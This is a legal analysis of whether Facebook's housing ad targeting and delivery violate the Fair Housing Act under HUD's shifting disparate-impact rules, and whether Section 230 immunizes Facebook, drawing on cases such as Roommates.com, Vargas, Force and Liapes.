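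HUD's 2020 rule never took effect. On October 25, 2020, the day before it was due to start, a federal court postponed it in *Massachusetts Fair Housing Center v. HUD*. Judge Mark Mastroianni found that HUD had probably failed to justify changes that risked "effectively neutering" disparate-impact liability. The 2013 rule therefore still applied when the Justice Department sued Facebook in June 2022. HUD (2023) formally restored the 2013 rule the following March, noting that HUD had always used a three-step approach.

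### One ad under both rules

In a hypothetical case, a landlord's eligible audience contains 50,000 Black users and 50,000 white users. Facebook shows the ad to 10,000 of them, of whom 6,500 are white and 3,500 are Black. The actual audience is therefore 65% white, and white users have a 13% chance of seeing the ad, compared with 7% for Black users.

| Issue | 2013 rule | 2020 rule |
|---|---|---|
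| Unequal effect | Passes, if missing an ad counts as harm | Probably passes, but the disparity must also be "significant" |
| Causation | Needs evidence beyond the 65% figure | Needs the same evidence, and delivery must be the direct cause |
| Justification | Facebook must prove that its practice is necessary | Plaintiff must first plead that it is arbitrary, artificial and unnecessary; the claim probably fails here |
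| Accurate prediction | No separate defense | Could defeat a claim that survived pleading |
| Less discriminatory alternative | Must serve Facebook's interest | Must serve it equally well without materially greater costs |

The 65% figure would not prove causation by itself. The plaintiff could target a second ad to the same audience, changing only the home's location or the picture. If that ad reached Black and white users evenly, differences in how often they go online could not explain the first result.

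The rules differ most over justification. Under the 2013 rule, Facebook would have to produce evidence that predicting clicks was necessary, perhaps by showing that landlords would otherwise pay much more for each inquiry. Under the 2020 rule, the plaintiff would have to explain at the outset why a practice that earns Facebook money serves no valid interest. Because the Justice Department named such interests in its complaint, Facebook would have had an easy ground for dismissal.

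If the claim survived, the prediction defense would probably depend on the model's accuracy, although HUD's wording is hard to apply to ads. Facebook might show that Black and white users with the same predicted response rate responded equally often. The department alleged that the model underestimated Black users' interest after advertisers had excluded them from earlier housing ads, which would weaken the defense if true. Facebook would hold most of the data needed to settle this.

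### Was there a less discriminatory alternative?

The Variance Reduction System that Facebook built under the settlement is the best evidence that there was a less discriminatory way to deliver housing ads. Once enough people have seen a housing ad, the system compares that group's makeup with the eligible audience's, then adjusts the ad's value in later auctions to bring the two closer. Facebook estimates race and ethnicity from surnames and locations, and uses group totals so that the delivery system doesn't receive a racial label for each user.

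The settlement required Facebook, by the end of 2023, to keep the variance to 10% or less for 91.7% of covered ads when measured by sex and 81.0% when measured by estimated race or ethnicity. If variance means the simple gap in shares, the invented ad's 15-point gap would exceed the limit. An ad with a 60% white audience would meet it, so the system makes delivery less discriminatory but can still leave white users one and a half times as likely as Black users to see an ad.

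Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested the system from outside with real-world ads in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*. They found that it reduced variance but also raised the cost of reaching each person, so the same budget reached fewer people. They criticized the settlement for counting ad impressions rather than people reached, and for letting Facebook narrow a gap by showing an ad to fewer people in the favored group.

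That cost could decide the case under the 2020 rule, which required an alternative to work equally well without materially greater costs. The objection would be weaker under the 2013 rule, because HUD had declined to add the words "equally effective" and Facebook would have to argue that the higher cost meant the alternative no longer served its interests. The researchers also tested their own approach, which reached more people in every group at lower cost than Facebook's system. If it worked at Facebook's scale, it would help a plaintiff under either rule.

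In a lawsuit over conduct before 2022, evidence rules might limit the use of a later repair or a settlement to prove fault. This would be less of a problem in a lawsuit over conduct since 2023, because the system already existed. If Facebook switched the system off after the settlement's end date, it would have to explain why an alternative it had operated for years was no longer practical.

The remedy is also open to a legal objection, because the system adjusts delivery using estimates of race. HUD (2026) now argues that disparate-impact liability pushes organizations toward racial balancing. HUD made that argument about recipients of federal funds, whose duties come from Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 rather than the Fair Housing Act, but an opponent could make a similar argument against a court order imposing the system on Facebook. In *Inclusive Communities*, the Supreme Court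 also warned against remedies that set racial targets or quotas. A plaintiff could answer that this system has no fixed racial target and moves delivery toward whatever audience the landlord made eligible.

### HUD's plan to delete the test

On January 14, 2026, HUD proposed deleting 100.500 and leaving disparate impact to the courts. It cited an April 2025 executive order that calls for eliminating disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". HUD also argued that its rule no longer reflected the case law and that removing it would cut unnecessary regulation.

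The argument about case law has some force, because in 2019 the federal appeals court that covers Texas read *Inclusive Communities* as setting a more demanding test than HUD's 2013 rule. But HUD also said its rules presumed discrimination whenever "any variance in outcomes exists". That misdescribes the 2013 test, which requires the plaintiff to prove that the defendant's practice caused the effect and allows the defendant to justify the practice.

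Twenty-four state attorneys general quickly issued a joint objection, announced in the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Leads Coalition of Attorneys General Opposing Rollback* (2026). According to the law firm Orrick's (2026) summary of their letter, they said the rule gave housing providers clarity and reduced litigation, and that HUD had ignored people's reliance on it. They also objected that HUD allowed 30 days for comments instead of its usual 60. HUD answered that deleting the rule would not "affect any rights or obligations" and that the public had already commented at length on earlier versions.

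That answer is accurate about the right to sue, because *Inclusive Communities* would still allow disparate-impact claims, but it understates the effect on enforcement. The National Housing Conference's *Housing Groups Express Serious Concerns About HUD's Disparate Impact Standard* pointed out that HUD's own investigators use the rule and HUD had already lowered the priority of such claims in September 2025. Fewer government investigations would matter even if the law stayed the same, because a Black user who suspects that Facebook withheld housing ads can't easily run a test with 80,000 deliveries.

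HUD also tried to limit state agencies' enforcement. In its September 2025 funding guidance, HUD told them not to issue findings based on disparate impact, according to the law firm WBK. States sued in March 2026, and a coalition of 16 attorneys general won relief from the funding conditions, according to the Arizona Attorney General's *Attorney General Mayes Secures Full Victory in Lawsuit*. That case did not decide whether HUD may delete its rule.

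The deletion was still a proposal on August 10, 2026, when HUD expanded the rulemaking to cover its Title VI regulations. Williams (2026) noted in *HUD Proposes to Eliminate Agency's Title VI Disparate Impact Regulations* that the expansion did not further change the Fair Housing Act part. Comments closed on October 9, and HUD does not appear to have issued a final rule by early December. Courts generally review only final rules, so a direct challenge would normally have to wait for one.

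### What *Loper Bright* leaves of a HUD rule

HUD also relied on *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), in which the Supreme Court held that courts must find the best reading of an ambiguous law themselves rather than defer to an agency's reasonable one. HUD concluded that its rules "do not carry deferential weight", so there was little point in keeping them.

That goes further than the decision requires. Judges can still give weight to an agency's view if they find it persuasive, especially if the agency adopted it early and has held it consistently. The three-step test has a long history in HUD's decisions and in the courts, but HUD's reversals since 2019 make it harder to present as a settled view. The advertising regulations have changed less. A court could still find HUD's 1989 ban on "selecting media or locations" to deny people housing information persuasive, but the government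 could no longer win simply by showing that HUD's reading was reasonable.

*Loper Bright* also left in place earlier precedents that had relied on deference. One of them, *MHANY Management v. County of Nassau* (2016), matters for a case against Facebook in New York. In that case, the appeals court whose rulings bind New York's federal courts followed HUD's 2013 rule and required plaintiffs to prove that a less discriminatory alternative existed. The court's earlier test had put that burden on the defendant. If HUD deletes the rule, plaintiffs could ask the court to return to the earlier test, and Facebook would then have to prove that nothing like the Variance Reduction System could have served its interests.

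## Does Section 230 protect Facebook?

Even if Facebook's ad system violated the Fair Housing Act, Facebook could defeat the claims by showing that Section 230 makes it immune. This provision of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. A website that only hosts a landlord's "no children" ad therefore usually can't be held liable for it, although a newspaper that prints the same ad can be.

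Facebook is immune from a claim if three conditions hold:

1. Facebook provides an "interactive computer service", a term that covers websites and apps.
2. The claim treats Facebook as the publisher or speaker of some information.
3. The information came from "another information content provider".

Facebook easily meets the first condition, so the dispute is about the other two. The third is harder to meet than it looks, because an information content provider is anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing content. If a landlord and Facebook developed an ad together, Facebook has no immunity for it.

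Section 230 has no exception for civil rights laws. It has one for federal criminal law, but the government's case against Facebook was civil. In *Force v. Facebook* (2019), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, held that the criminal-law exception does not apply to civil suits. The same court had already applied the usual immunity test to a federal agency's civil suit in *FTC v. LeadClick* (2016).

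### Craigslist and Roommates.com

In 2008, two appeals courts applied Section 230 to housing websites and reached different results. A Chicago civil rights group had sued Craigslist over housing ads in which users stated racial and other preferences. The Seventh Circuit, which covers Illinois, held that Craigslist was immune. The U.S. Department of Justice later said that Craigslist had made no effort to classify its users or promote their posts, and had let everyone see everything.

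Roommates.com matched people who had a spare room with people looking for one. Users had to state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children, and choose from menus whom they would live with. The site used the answers to decide which listings each person saw. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, held that the site had no immunity for its questions or its filtering. It reasoned that a website helps develop content if it "contributes materially" to what makes the content unlawful. The site kept its immunity for a blank "Additional Comments" box, where users decided what to write.

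Four years later, the Ninth Circuit held that the Fair Housing Act doesn't cover a person's choice of roommate, so the site had not broken that law. In *Uh-Oh, the Ninth Circuit Is Messing Again With Its Roommates Ruling*, Goldman argues that this turned the 2008 decision into "dicta", or remarks that don't bind later courts. Courts have still used that decision's test, including the Second Circuit in *LeadClick*.

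### Facebook's argument

In 2018, Facebook asked the New York court to dismiss the National Fair Housing Alliance's suit, arguing that Section 230 made it immune. It said that advertisers wrote the ads and chose whom to exclude, so whatever made the ads allegedly unlawful was "controlled by third-party advertisers", according to the filing quoted in MediaPost's *Facebook Seeks Dismissal Of Suit Over Discriminatory Housing Ads*. Facebook called its menus neutral tools. In a later filing, quoted in MediaPost's *Facebook Strikes Back Against DOJ Over Illegal Housing Ads*, it said that its tools had "predominantly lawful uses" because the vast majority of its ads had nothing to do with housing. A bridal shop, for example, can lawfully aim its ads at women.

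Facebook also argued that choosing an audience is a normal part of publishing. Newspapers sell sporting-goods stores space in the sports section, and advertisers pick magazines and television programs for their audiences. The U.S. Department of Justice replied that anyone can pick up the sports section, whereas Facebook can stop a user from seeing an ad at all.

That reply shows why Facebook's tools might do more harm than a newspaper's layout, but not that Facebook was doing something other than publishing. Newspapers have been liable for where they put ads. In *Pittsburgh Press* (1973), the Supreme Court upheld an order that stopped a newspaper from placing job ads in columns labeled by sex. Section 230 gives websites a defense that the newspaper lacked, so the government's stronger argument was that Facebook had helped develop the content.

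### The Justice Department's three replies

In its August 2018 brief, the department first argued that Facebook had built the categories that advertisers used. Users had to give their sex and age to join, and Facebook inferred much more from their activity. It could label someone as interested in "Disabled Parking Permit" without the person knowing. The department compared this to *Fraley v. Facebook* (2011), in which a court denied Facebook immunity for ads that presented users' clicks as endorsements of products. But in *Fraley* Facebook had created something that other users saw, whereas users don't see a targeting label, and it doesn't change how the landlord's ad looks.

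The department's second argument was that Facebook invited landlords to make unlawful choices. This is its best argument about trait-based targeting, because a menu that lets a landlord exclude women closely resembles the questions on Roommates.com. Facebook compared itself instead to Grindr, a dating app that had won immunity after a man's former boyfriend used fake profiles to send strangers to harass him. The department answered that Grindr's menus offered only lawful choices, such as sexual preferences, and no option to harass someone. Facebook's menus offered landlords a choice that was itself unlawful. But unlike Roommates.com's questions, the menus were optional, so a landlord could ignore them and advertise to everyone.

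Third, the department argued that Facebook itself used discriminatory criteria to deliver ads, much as Roommates.com had not notified parents of listings marked "no children". But to show that this delivery violated section 3604(c), the department described it as publishing, which Section 230 protects. The department therefore still had to show that Facebook had developed content.

The August brief mainly concerned Facebook carrying out exclusions that advertisers had chosen. The Justice Department's *United States’ Statement of Interest* (2018), filed that November in a separate class action in California, went further, arguing that Facebook "ultimately decides for each ad which users will see it". It also pointed out that the plaintiffs' theory would not require Facebook to police what ads said. That weakens a common argument for immunity, that websites can't be expected to check everything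 their users post.

### *Vargas v. Facebook*

The National Fair Housing Alliance's suit settled before the court ruled on immunity, but a similar suit in California produced a ruling. Rosemarie Vargas, a disabled Hispanic single mother in New York City, had searched for an apartment on Facebook Marketplace. In early 2019, she and a white friend sat side by side and ran the same search. The friend allegedly got more ads for homes in places Vargas wanted to live, including ads that Vargas didn't receive.

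The trial judge, William Orrick of the Northern District of California, dismissed the case in *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss with Prejudice* (2021). He held that Vargas and the other plaintiffs lacked standing, which requires a concrete personal injury, because they hadn't identified any suitable ad that a landlord had hidden from them. He added that Section 230 would bar the claims anyway, because advertisers of all kinds could use the tools but didn't have to, and the tools were not "inherently discriminatory".

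An appeals panel reversed both rulings by two votes to one in June 2023 and amended its decision that October, without changing the result. In the Ninth Circuit's *Vargas v. Facebook, Inc* (2023), the majority treated Facebook as a "co-developer" of content and rejected three attempts to distinguish Roommates.com:

- **Facebook didn't make users disclose every trait.** It required their sex and age and inferred other traits. The majority thought this made Facebook more of a developer, because it could work out things that users hadn't meant to reveal.
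- **Landlords didn't have to discriminate.** Roommates.com users didn't have to either, since its menus let them accept everyone.
- **The tools were open to all advertisers.** Facebook had promoted them with success stories from a housing developer, a real estate agency and a rental search tool. Offering a "patently discriminatory tool" knowingly to housing advertisers did not become neutral because others could use it too.

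The majority's answer on neutrality is persuasive because Facebook didn't have to offer every advertiser the same targeting options. Upturn (2018), a nonprofit that studies technology and civil rights, noted that it had urged Facebook in 2016 to classify housing, credit and job ads automatically, and that Facebook had done so. Facebook could therefore have let bridal shops exclude women while removing that option for landlords, as it later agreed to do.

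Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, objects that a website could now lose immunity for offering the wrong options, even if no advertiser selects them. He also faults the majority for not engaging with many rulings that applied Section 230 to discrimination claims, including *Craigslist*. Goldman is right about immunity, but losing it doesn't make Facebook liable. Vargas would still have to prove that she missed a paid ad because of Facebook's tools. His second objection is a good reason not to put too much weight on the decision, which is also unpublished and therefore not binding precedent.

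Judge John Owens dissented only on standing and didn't discuss Section 230. He wrote that suitable apartments might not have existed or been on Facebook, and that the friend might have seen free listings posted by ordinary users, which didn't use the targeting tools. The majority thought it plausible that at least one of the listings was a paid ad, given how much advertising Facebook carries.

The Supreme Court declined to hear Facebook's appeal in February 2024. The appeal was about standing, according to Mealey's *High Court Won't Hear Meta's Appeal Over Standing In Biased Housing Ads* (2024), so the Court's refusal did not endorse the Section 230 ruling. The case went back to the trial court and appeared "headed for discovery", the stage at which each side must hand over evidence, according to Law360's *Vargas et al v. Facebook, Inc*. It's unclear what happened after that.

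### Who can show an injury?

Standing remains a serious obstacle for private plaintiffs. In the Fourth Circuit's *Neuhtah Opiotennione v. Bozzuto Management Company* (2025), a 55-year-old woman sued apartment managers who aimed Facebook ads at people aged 50 or younger. She sued under local laws because the Fair Housing Act doesn't cover age. The court held that she had no standing because she had only scrolled through her News Feed and waited for ads to appear. It distinguished her case from that of Vargas, who had searched alongside a friend and received different results.

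The court also reasoned that Facebook's algorithm, not the managers, determined who within the target group got the ads, so the plaintiff couldn't plausibly show that she would have received them without the age limit. Users who sue landlords can lose because Facebook made the final choice of who saw the ads, while users who sue Facebook over its menus may struggle to show that any landlord excluded them. The government largely avoids this problem because it can sue to enforce federal law without having missed an ad itself.

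### Delivery without an advertiser's choice

*Vargas* concerned menus that landlords could use to exclude people from seeing their ads. The court didn't decide whether Facebook is immune when a landlord asks to reach everyone and the personalization algorithms show the ad disproportionately to one group.

In a brief filed in the same California class action as the department's November brief, Upturn argued that a claim about delivery doesn't treat Facebook as the publisher of someone else's content. The alleged violation is Facebook's own conduct in steering the ad away from protected groups, regardless of the ad's wording. To show that advertisers didn't control this, Upturn quoted Facebook's help pages, where the company told advertisers that if men produced more results at a lower cost than women, it would "automatically spend more of your budget on the men".

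Upturn also argued that even if the court treated Facebook as a publisher, Facebook develops content when it uses protected characteristics to direct ads, as Roommates.com had done with its email notices. It made the same argument about Lookalike Audiences, whose members Facebook chooses without telling the advertiser who they are. Facebook clearly creates that list of people, but users don't see the list, so Facebook could argue that the only relevant content is the landlord's ad.

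The main obstacle to Upturn's position is *Force v. Facebook*, which the Second Circuit decided in July 2019, four months after HUD charged Facebook. Victims of Hamas attacks in Israel and their families alleged that Facebook's algorithms had shown Hamas's posts to people likely to be interested in them. The majority held that matching content with readers is part of publishing, even when an algorithm does it. It also held that Facebook hadn't developed the posts, because its algorithms passed them on essentially unchanged and applied the same objective factors to posts on any subject. Chief Judge Robert Katzmann disagreed, arguing that Facebook sends a message of its own when it suggests friends and groups.

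The government filed its 2022 complaint in Manhattan, where *Force* was binding. Facebook would have had a straightforward argument that the landlord wrote the ad, Facebook delivered it unchanged, and choosing its recipients was publishing.

The government could have distinguished *Force* in two ways. First, the victims' case in *Force* depended on what Hamas had posted, which the algorithms allegedly helped reach more people, whereas an ordinary apartment ad is lawful and the alleged violation lies entirely in who receives it. Goldman, who generally favors broad immunity, called this situation "more vexing" than the one in *Vargas*, because either Facebook added the illegality or "no one is responsible". Second, the *Force* majority described algorithms that were neutral between subjects, such as soccer and plumbing, while the Fair Housing Act requires neutrality between people. An algorithm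 could handle every kind of ad in the same way and still use a person's sex to decide who sees an apartment ad.

These distinctions are good, but they mostly address whether Facebook contributed to the illegality. Facebook could still argue that an audience isn't "information" and that nobody develops an ad by choosing its readers. If Section 230 left no one responsible for the skew, Facebook could say that was for Congress to fix.

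Facebook's immunity could depend on how its algorithms chose the audience for housing ads. In the Roommates.com case, the Ninth Circuit contrasted the site's filtering with that of ordinary search engines, which don't use unlawful criteria to limit their results. The government could compare Facebook to Roommates.com if it proved that Facebook used sex or race to pick who saw housing ads. But if it proved only that predictions about clicks produced a racial skew, Facebook would look more like a search engine. Section 230 would therefore be more likely to block a disparate-impact claim than a claim of intentional discrimination.

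### Later rulings on algorithms

*Liapes*, the California insurance-ad case, is the closest ruling on delivery. The trial court held that Facebook's tools were neutral, but the appeals court reversed, relying on the allegation that the delivery algorithm used age and gender even when the advertiser had not excluded anyone. The appeals court said this made Facebook "more akin to a content developer", in a passage quoted in MediaPost's *Courts Side Against Meta In Battles Over Discriminatory Ads*. The California Supreme Court declined to review the decision in January 2024 (Bloomberg Law, *Facebook Denied Review for Alleged Discriminatory Ad Algorithms*, 2024).

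The ruling supports the government if Facebook used protected characteristics directly, but its reasoning is thin. Nearly every personalized ad service learns about users and chooses ads accordingly, so treating that alone as content development would remove immunity from most such services. Goldman accused the court of "cutting several analytical corners", including treating ad targeting like a retail sale. The decision also doesn't bind federal courts on the meaning of Section 230.

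In July 2025, a trial court in Washington, D.C., denied Facebook's motion to dismiss the Equal Rights Center's suit over for-profit college ads, so Section 230 has not yet stopped that case. But this is an early ruling under local law, and no federal court has to follow it.

Two federal appeals courts have disagreed about recommendation algorithms outside advertising. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), the Third Circuit allowed a mother to pursue claims over the death of her 10-year-old daughter. TikTok had recommended the girl a video of a "blackout challenge", in which people choke themselves until they pass out, and she died attempting it. The Supreme Court had recently treated platforms' curation of posts as the platforms' own expression, so the Third Circuit concluded that TikTok's recommendations were its own speech, which Section 230 doesn't protect.

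That reasoning would help the government defeat Section 230 immunity if applied to housing ads, but it would also invite a First Amendment defense. *Pittsburgh Press* partly answers that defense, because the Supreme Court found no First Amendment right to publish ads for illegal job discrimination. However, those ads openly stated a preference, unlike a neutral apartment ad.

The Fourth Circuit, which covers Maryland, Virginia, West Virginia and the Carolinas, took a view closer to *Force* in *M.P. v. Meta* (2025). The plaintiff was the daughter of Clementa Pinckney, one of nine people murdered by a white supremacist at a Charleston church in 2015. As the ABA Journal reported, she alleged that Facebook's algorithms had connected the killer with communities that made his views more extreme. The court held that Facebook was immune because arranging and displaying other people's posts is publishing.

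*M.P.* may be less damaging to a housing claim than it first appears. In *Henderson v. Source for Public Data* (2022), the Fourth Circuit had held that a claim treats a service as a publisher only if the claim depends on the information's content being improper. Pinckney's daughter argued that racist posts were harmful, but a claim about a skewed audience doesn't require anything to be wrong with the apartment ad.

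The Supreme Court hasn't resolved the disagreement. In 2023 it decided a case about YouTube's recommendations without ruling on the scope of Section 230. In a dissent, Justice Thomas (2024) criticized the Court for passing up another chance to define it and warned of "danger in delay". The Court later declined to hear *M.P.* as well.

The choice of court could therefore matter a great deal if the government sued Facebook again. In New York, the government would have to show how its case differs from *Force*. In California, it could start from the Roommates.com decision and cite *Vargas* as support, though *Vargas* isn't binding. In 2018, Facebook asked to move the National Fair Housing Alliance's suit from New York to California.
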